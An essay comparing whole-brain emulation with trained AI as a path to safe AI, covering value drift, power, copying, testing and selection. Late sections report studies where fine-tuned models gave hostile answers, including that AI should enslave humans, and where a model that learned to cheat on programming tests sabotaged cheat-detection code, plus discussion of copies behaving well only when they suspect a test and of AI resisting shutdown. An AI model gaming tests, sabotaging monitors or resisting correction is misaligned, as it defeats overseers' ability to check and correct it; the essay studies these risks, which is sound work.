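Whether the gap between conduct and values counts against emulation depends on what we want the emulation to match. A faithful copy wants whatever the person wants now, including things she will regret. It also falls short of her reflective values as often as she does, if she has any settled ones. That problem is real but familiar, and the useful question is whether some other kind of AI would do better.

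Weakness of will is sometimes good by another standard, which is what other people could reasonably accept. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck thinks he is being weak, but readers are glad he is, because his sympathy is better than his principles. Huck might have changed his principles with more information and careful thought, but some people might still approve of cruelty no matter how much they thought about it.

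Suppose we could make faithful copies of the quartet player and of two fanatics who think it right to persecute their neighbours, and would still think so after careful reflection. One fanatic acts on this belief, while the other is too afraid of prison to do so.

| Person copied | Does what the person wants now | Lives up to the person's reflective values | Behaves in a way others could accept |
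|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet player who breaks small promises | Yes | Not always | Mostly |
| Fanatic who persecutes his neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fanatic who is afraid of prison | Yes | No | Yes, while he is afraid |

The bold fanatic has the smallest gap between conduct and reflective values and is the most dangerous of the three. So choosing someone with great integrity isn't enough to make an emulation safe for other people, because safety also depends on what that person believes.

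Dale and Saad think the right standard may depend on what a system can affect. An assistant that can affect only its owner may reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. An emulation that only plays string quartets needs to satisfy little more than its own wants. The more an emulation can affect other people, the more its conduct has to be something they could accept. By that standard, a copy of the frightened fanatic would be acceptable only while it had something to fear.

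## Whether human values would hold under an emulation's conditions

If the fanatic who fears prison were accurately copied onto a computer that no police force could reach, the copy would have the same values but might behave very differently. Contraception similarly changed what sexual desire led to without changing the desire itself. So even if an emulation is accurate and the person copied is decent, critics can still ask what her motives would lead to inside a computer.

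Contraception was a single change in the conditions people live under, but an emulation might face several at once. It might think much faster than its original, have copies, edit its own mind, lack a body and hold far more power over other people. Each of these changes could stop a motive from leading to the behavior it usually produces.

### Speed

Suppose the quartet player's emulation runs a thousand times faster than her brain did.

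| What happens outside | Calendar time | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A friend pauses before answering | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A hospital visit | 1 hour | 42 days |
| A friend's night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months |
| A year passes | 1 year | 1,000 years |

The human original visits her friends because she loves them, but also because a visit takes only an afternoon. The emulation could slow itself down to talk to them, but its fast colleagues would get six weeks ahead for every hour it spent with them. It might love its friends as much as she does but hardly ever see them. It would spend most of its time with other fast emulations, and might come to care more about their approval than about that of anyone outside.

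A thousand years is also far longer than anyone has observed a human mind. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she gives up a particular value, such as her belief that she must not betray a friend. The chance that she still has it after 50 years, and after 1,000, is

$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Someone who followed her for 50 years would probably see no change, and couldn't tell this small risk from no risk at all. Engineers could run a test copy fast enough to live through the thousand years in one year. But they would need other fast minds to check what it had done. They would also have to give it company that ran as fast as it did, or the test would mostly show the effects of solitude.

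The risk may change over time. In one online exchange about emulation, a commenter said he could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone he would now find horrifying. Someone replied that minds become much more stable after childhood and that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter answered that this is mostly because people judge the change by their new values. That seems right, so an emulation's approval of what it had become would be weak evidence that the original person would approve.

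### Copying and editing

Fear of death makes people careful, and it also makes threats work. An emulation that saved a copy of itself last night might think it had only a day's memories to lose. It could then take risks that the original person never would, including the risk of being caught.

Not everyone would see a copy's survival as their own. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the traveller survived, and slightly fewer thought the traveller died. Someone who thinks the traveller died might be terrified of deletion even if she had a thousand copies. So copying could nearly remove the fear of death in one person and make it a daily problem for another.

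Copying also complicates people's sense of fairness. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of one person should share one vote and one set of rights, since otherwise someone could win an election by copying herself. People have never had to decide how copies of one person should split a vote, or which copy has to keep a promise they all remember making.

Editing resembles contraception more closely than the other changes do. People who break a promise usually feel guilty, and they apologize partly to relieve the guilt. An emulation that could edit out its guilt would get the relief without apologizing, and it could remove its loneliness without calling anyone. Editing could also help Frankfurt's reluctant addict get rid of his craving, so it isn't always a threat to a person's values. But the result depends on what the emulation wants when it makes the change, and some changes would remove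 the wish to reverse them.

### Losing the body

People work and trade partly because they get hungry, and they have reason to be good to those who may one day nurse them. An emulation would need electricity and hardware instead, and would depend on whoever supplied them. If it controlled its own supply, it might not need anyone. Tiredness also ends many quarrels, and old age has ended the rule of many dictators, but an emulation might not tire or age.

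Engineers would probably give an emulation a simulated body, since a brain normally receives signals from one. Spinal cord injuries, which block some of these signals, offer some evidence of how losing them affects emotion. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with such injuries, and many reported feeling less anger and fear than before they were injured. Later studies mostly found little or no loss of emotion. The later results are mildly reassuring, but the patients still had hormones, appetites and faces, and still needed other people, which may not be true of an emulation.

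A simulated body would also need hormone levels, and someone would have to choose them. That choice could affect how an emulation handled power.

### Power over other people

A powerful person needs other people's help less and has less reason to fear punishment, so how she treats them depends more on how much she likes them. *3. Uploading* argues that very few autocrats have been close to well aligned with their citizens. It also argues that dictators want other people to do as they say, so an emulated dictator would not be content with a virtual palace.

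We can't tell from history how much of this is due to power itself, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by appointing the leaders. Each leader decided how much money to take and how much to leave their followers. The followers lost 6 units for every 5 the leader gained by taking more, so the group as a whole became poorer. Some leaders had more followers than others, or more options to choose from.

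In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers or more options. The second experiment had 240 participants and followed leaders over repeated decisions. Participants had said beforehand how a responsible leader should divide the money, and the leaders knew the group's answer. Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty made fewer selfish decisions at first, but power still affected them. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

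Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a simple model. A leader starts with *L* and chooses an amount *x*, each unit of which is worth *l* to the leader. Taking more than the group's norm *n* has a psychological cost κ for each unit over the norm, and they assume that this cost falls as power *p* rises:

$$U(x) = L + l\,x - \kappa(p)\,\max(x - n,\ 0)$$

Suppose *l* is 5. If κ is 7, the leader loses a net 2 on each unit taken over the norm, and so stops at the norm. If power lowers κ to 4, the leader gains a net 1 on each unit and takes as much as possible. A fall in κ from 5.1 to 4.9 would have the same effect. In this model, someone could behave perfectly for years and then very badly after a small increase in power. The experiments didn't measure κ, and real people probably change less abruptly.

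A different kind of experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, gives the testosterone finding some support. Researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told all of them that they had the best score on a leadership test. They told half that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Mead (2018) reports that power increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone.

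This was not an exact repeat of either of Bendahan's experiments. Some of the research behind those experiments has also replicated badly. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2006 finding that powerful people are worse at taking someone else's perspective. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project, tested this on more than 3,000 people and found no clear effect. Bendahan's team also cites a small 2011 study in which testosterone made people worse at reading emotions. Amos Nadler and colleagues gave testosterone or a placebo to 643 men and found no such effect. These failures weaken the explanation more than the main result, since the leaders with more power did take more.

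The experiments are weak evidence of how an emulation would behave with control over a city or an army, because the leaders had only a few followers, modest sums at stake and ordinary lives to return to. But the results do suggest that examiners shouldn't rely on how honest someone was before she had power. And if testosterone does matter, the engineers who set an emulation's hormone levels would also be adjusting its character, perhaps without meaning to.

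### Human safety problems

Wei Dai notes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that machine-learning systems tend to make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems, which he calls human safety problems. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small and poorly defined range of situations, and behave badly in many situations outside it.

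He gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. That person would have to decide whether it is all right to turn off the game, whether saving it first helps if nobody will ever start it again, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy. Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because the computer might do more good running something else. Most people have no reliable instincts about such questions, but emulations would have to answer them about one another, and perhaps about their own copies.

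A commenter thought instincts were a safer guide than reflection, because reflection can lead people to grand theories that require killing a whole class of people, even when they feel that this is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings were trained on a very narrow set of experiences. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning can check each other, although both can fail in the same direction, as when people join cults. Another researcher pointed out that explicit reasoning has already worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. That is a good reason for some optimism, but people have usually had years to notice their mistakes, and others around them who weren't making the same ones.

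Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. People who are certain of their values can tell an AI to block any message that might change them, but people who think they still have a lot to learn about morality would lose the chance to learn if they did this, so they are easier to corrupt. By this argument, the thoughtful people engineers would most like to copy might be among the hardest to protect.

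He proposes keeping emulated people in a safe and familiar virtual environment, with company and support, protected from drastic changes and from manipulation by powerful outside agents. A powerful AI would then have the ultimate goal of acting on what these people would conclude after careful reflection. Running them for long enough would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from living people. If the living people became corrupted, the AI might later work out what the protected group would have concluded.

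One researcher said he would often trust people who are in a situation more than people reasoning about it from far away. Another replied that the protected group could choose whatever experiences they thought they needed. Even if the emulated people were comfortable, they might work out that they are in a simulation and behave differently, or they might favour themselves over the people outside.

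The proposal avoids most of the changes. The quartet player could keep her normal speed, her simulated body and her friends, with nobody copying or editing her. But her group's conclusions would direct a powerful AI, and knowing she had such enormous power might affect her judgement.

### Testing copies and starting them again

Salamon and Shulman suggest a different protection, testing an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point before giving it a carefully limited role. A living person can't be tested this way because she remembers earlier tests. Shulman describes using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software.

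Suppose engineers put copies of the quartet player in 10,000 different staged situations, and none of them betrays a friend. If the situations are a fair sample of those the emulation will meet, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate of betrayal is below about

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

This is an excellent result for one person. But if a company ran a million copies and each faced one such situation, as many as 300 might still betray a friend. The staged situations also wouldn't be a fair sample if the real ones offered more power, or if the copies suspected a test and behaved well for that reason, like the fanatic who is afraid of prison.

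Restarting the emulation from its saved state every week after the tests would help against the slow drift in the thousand-year example. It would help much less if the emulation's values changed as soon as it gained power, because every fresh copy would respond the same way.

If each of the 10,000 tests lasted a day for the copy, the engineers would have created and deleted 27 years of experience. How bad this is depends on what makes deletion wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks deleting the last copy of an emulation would be like murder because it would destroy irreplaceable knowledge and experience. On this view, deleting a test copy matters much less if another copy survives. Dai objects that such a view ignores whether the copy was happy or suffering. If that matters too, the engineers would have to consider what each test was like for the copy and what good experiences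 it would have had if it had continued.

One commenter on *3. Uploading* would accept experimenting on an emulation and editing it to make it more trustworthy if humanity could not align AI and was in desperate danger. The commenter admitted that this would be dystopian and close to slavery. An emulated brain might be easier to align than an unfamiliar neural network, because researchers would have full access to it and a century of neuroscience to draw on. But someone who had agreed to be copied in order to help might reasonably stop wanting to help if she were treated this way.

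### Selection among copies

If companies or emulations can make copies freely, natural selection could start again with minds instead of genes. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined people with hobbies, friendships and a sense of humour competing with others who cared only about getting more resources and making more copies. Selection had favoured some pleasures and displays in the past even though they took time and resources, but it might not do so among minds that could acquire useful skills without everything that usually came with them. The people who kept their hobbies could then lose out, and in the worst case even consciousness might disappear.

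Suppose 1% of emulations are happy to be copied for any job, while the rest are more selective, and in each round of copying the willing ones end up with 10% more copies. If *p*₀ is their share at the start and *s* is their advantage, then after *t* rounds

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

The willing emulations become a majority after 49 rounds of copying. If each round takes a week, that would take less than a year, whereas 49 generations of ordinary humans would take around 1,400 years. The population as a whole could become very different from humanity even if every emulation were perfectly faithful to its original and nobody's values changed.

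Selection would also act more directly on emulations than it did on our ancestors, because a copy inherits everything its predecessor has learned. Some people already like the idea of having many copies, so selection could favour emulations that value being copied for its own sake. Their goals would then match reproductive success, but they would no longer value most of what people care about.

Shulman thinks competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. A company could save an emulation when it was most rested and alert, copy it for a task of less than an hour, then delete the copy and start again. He estimates this could multiply productivity several times. Emulations that objected to being deleted would be more expensive. If competition drove wages down to the cost of running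 an emulation, even a modest advantage would let those willing to be deleted outbid the others for computers.

He adds an example about war. Suppose one country can destroy another by attacking first, but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism might see it as little worse than its normal practice of deleting and replacing copies, so it would be more willing to attack.

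But Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make the world safer. Two rival states could send joint teams of trusted copies to inspect each other's computers, then reset the inspectors so they couldn't take secrets home. Such arrangements might stop the competition before it did too much damage to human values. But the same reliable copies could police a permanent dictatorship. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, because they would influence everything that came after.

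In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that Shulman exaggerates. Families and small firms often share values, but nations rarely do, which suggests that keeping values the same becomes more expensive as groups grow. It may also be impossible to merge a trained surgeon and a trained accountant into one mind, so a company that always went back to one saved copy could lose most of what the others had learned. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits of cooperation at a lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would run only as long as it earned enough to cover its costs.

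Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such agreements peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would require. This makes Shulman's extreme outcome less likely, but the concern remains because even on Hanson's account, people who don't much mind ending when the money runs out would gradually become more common.

A commenter in another discussion suggested that heavily modified minds might outcompete both kinds of emulation. In the commenter's example, one company uses only faithful copies of people, while its rival gives minds a working memory of a million items and makes a hundred other changes that no human brain could support. If the rival's minds are much more productive, the first company has to make similar changes or close. The writer they were answering hoped governments would ban reckless modifications, or that emulations would find ways to improve themselves without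 losing their values. Regulation would have to be international to work, since a country that allowed the changes could quickly become richer than the others.

But the abstract of Shulman's 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies the same argument to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply, so competition isn't a reason to prefer trained AI to emulations.

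### How human-like an AI's motives have to be

A trained AI would have many of the same opportunities as an emulation, but it might not start with anything like human motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that the motives of trained AI systems may be quite alien, but denies that this alone would be catastrophic. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often assume that an AI's motives must be exactly right.

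An AI's values might have to be very precise if it were going to take control and reshape the world according to its goals. Carlsmith wants developers to build a less ambitious AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. Such an AI needs to recognize certain actions as unacceptable, which may require less precision than choosing the best possible future. He compares this to recognizing pictures of cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures.

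He also imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI will sometimes behave differently from the first, but it won't necessarily lie in the situations where lying would be dangerous. Two honest people can similarly disagree about odd cases and both be trustworthy. An alien concept makes the AI's behaviour harder to predict, but not necessarily catastrophic.

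This argument can help the case for emulation too. A faithful copy of an honest person would have the ordinary human concept of honesty, and it could refuse to seize power even if its values were imperfect. But besides whether an agent rejects certain actions, Carlsmith considers how much it wants power, how satisfied it would be without it, and how much it fears failing in an attempt to get it. An emulation with a saved copy might fear failure less, and a thousand years of thinking might give it better plans, so its restraint would depend more on its honesty.

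Trained AI may also have one advantage over emulations by Carlsmith's standard. He wants a system that accepts being shut down and having its values changed. He notes that people generally resist both, because to them shutdown means death and changing their values means brainwashing. Developers can at least try to train an AI to accept correction, whereas a faithful emulation of almost anyone would object. Carlsmith recognizes that it may be very difficult to make a powerful AI this obedient while it pursues long-term goals. He also finds relying on superhuman minds with alien motives extremely scary, and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone builds them.

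### When narrow training changes wider conduct

Experiments on language models show why alien motives are hard to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Yet when asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

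For comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile. So the hostility apparently depended on what the code implied about the kind of assistant that would write it. The researchers had not expected such a small amount of training to have such a large effect.

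Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. Around the time it learned to cheat, it started to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

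People don't seem this fragile. A locksmith who learns to pick locks seldom becomes a burglar, and someone who bluffs at poker can still be honest with her friends. This favours copying a human mind, although people can become crueller in jobs that require cruelty. An emulation would keep learning, and nobody knows how much a century of narrow work would change its character.

The same experiments also show an advantage of trained AI. Betley and colleagues could change one feature of the training, run the model again and see what happened. Anthropic's researchers found a partial remedy in the same way. Nobody can do this with a human emulation because none exists. If one did, each experiment would be an experiment on a person.

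Whether we understand an emulation better than an AI therefore depends on the conditions. We know far more about human motives than about an AI's, and in a familiar setting we could predict an emulation's first weeks much better than those of an unfamiliar AI. But we have never observed a human mind running as software. Trained AI systems already run this way, so developers can directly observe how they behave when people copy them, restart them or give them new tools, though they learn much less about why.

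### A known flaw or an unknown goal

Known flaws are easier to guard against. If a treasurer is tempted by money, the club can require two signatures on every cheque. If nobody knows what the treasurer wants, the club doesn't know whether to protect the money, the membership list or the building.

Suppose an emulation has a 30% chance of trying to abuse its power in ways its designers expect, and safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts. Suppose a trained AI has only a 10% chance of pursuing a harmful goal, but because nobody has identified the goal, safeguards stop just a third of its attempts. The chances that each succeeds are

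$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10 \times 0.67 \approx 7\%$$

The emulation is more likely than the AI to try but less likely to succeed. This safety advantage disappears if the safeguards rely on how people behave in ordinary life. If a fast emulation with many copies got around half of the safeguards, its chance of success would rise to 15%, about twice the AI's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a known flaw is preferable only if we can still recognize it under the new conditions.

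*3. Uploading* argues that conditions would change too much for human values to hold, and that uploading is more dangerous than AI. It claims that only a well-aligned AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, could enforce laws against people who were improving themselves so quickly. If that is right, emulation can't replace solving the alignment problem, because policing the emulations would require an aligned AI. The argument is strongest if anyone can upload and upgrade without limit, and weaker for a few carefully chosen people who run at normal speed, can't edit themselves and have no authority over anyone else.

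Human flaws can also be worse than alien ones in some respects. An AI with a strange goal might kill people because they were in its way, but it would have no particular reason to want them to suffer. Some people do want their enemies to suffer. One opponent of emulation, thinking of religious ancestors, warned that at least one person alive would probably recreate Hell and start sending people there if they could. Knowing exactly what such a person wanted would help others stop them, but it wouldn't make a copy of them a better choice than an AI with unknown goals.
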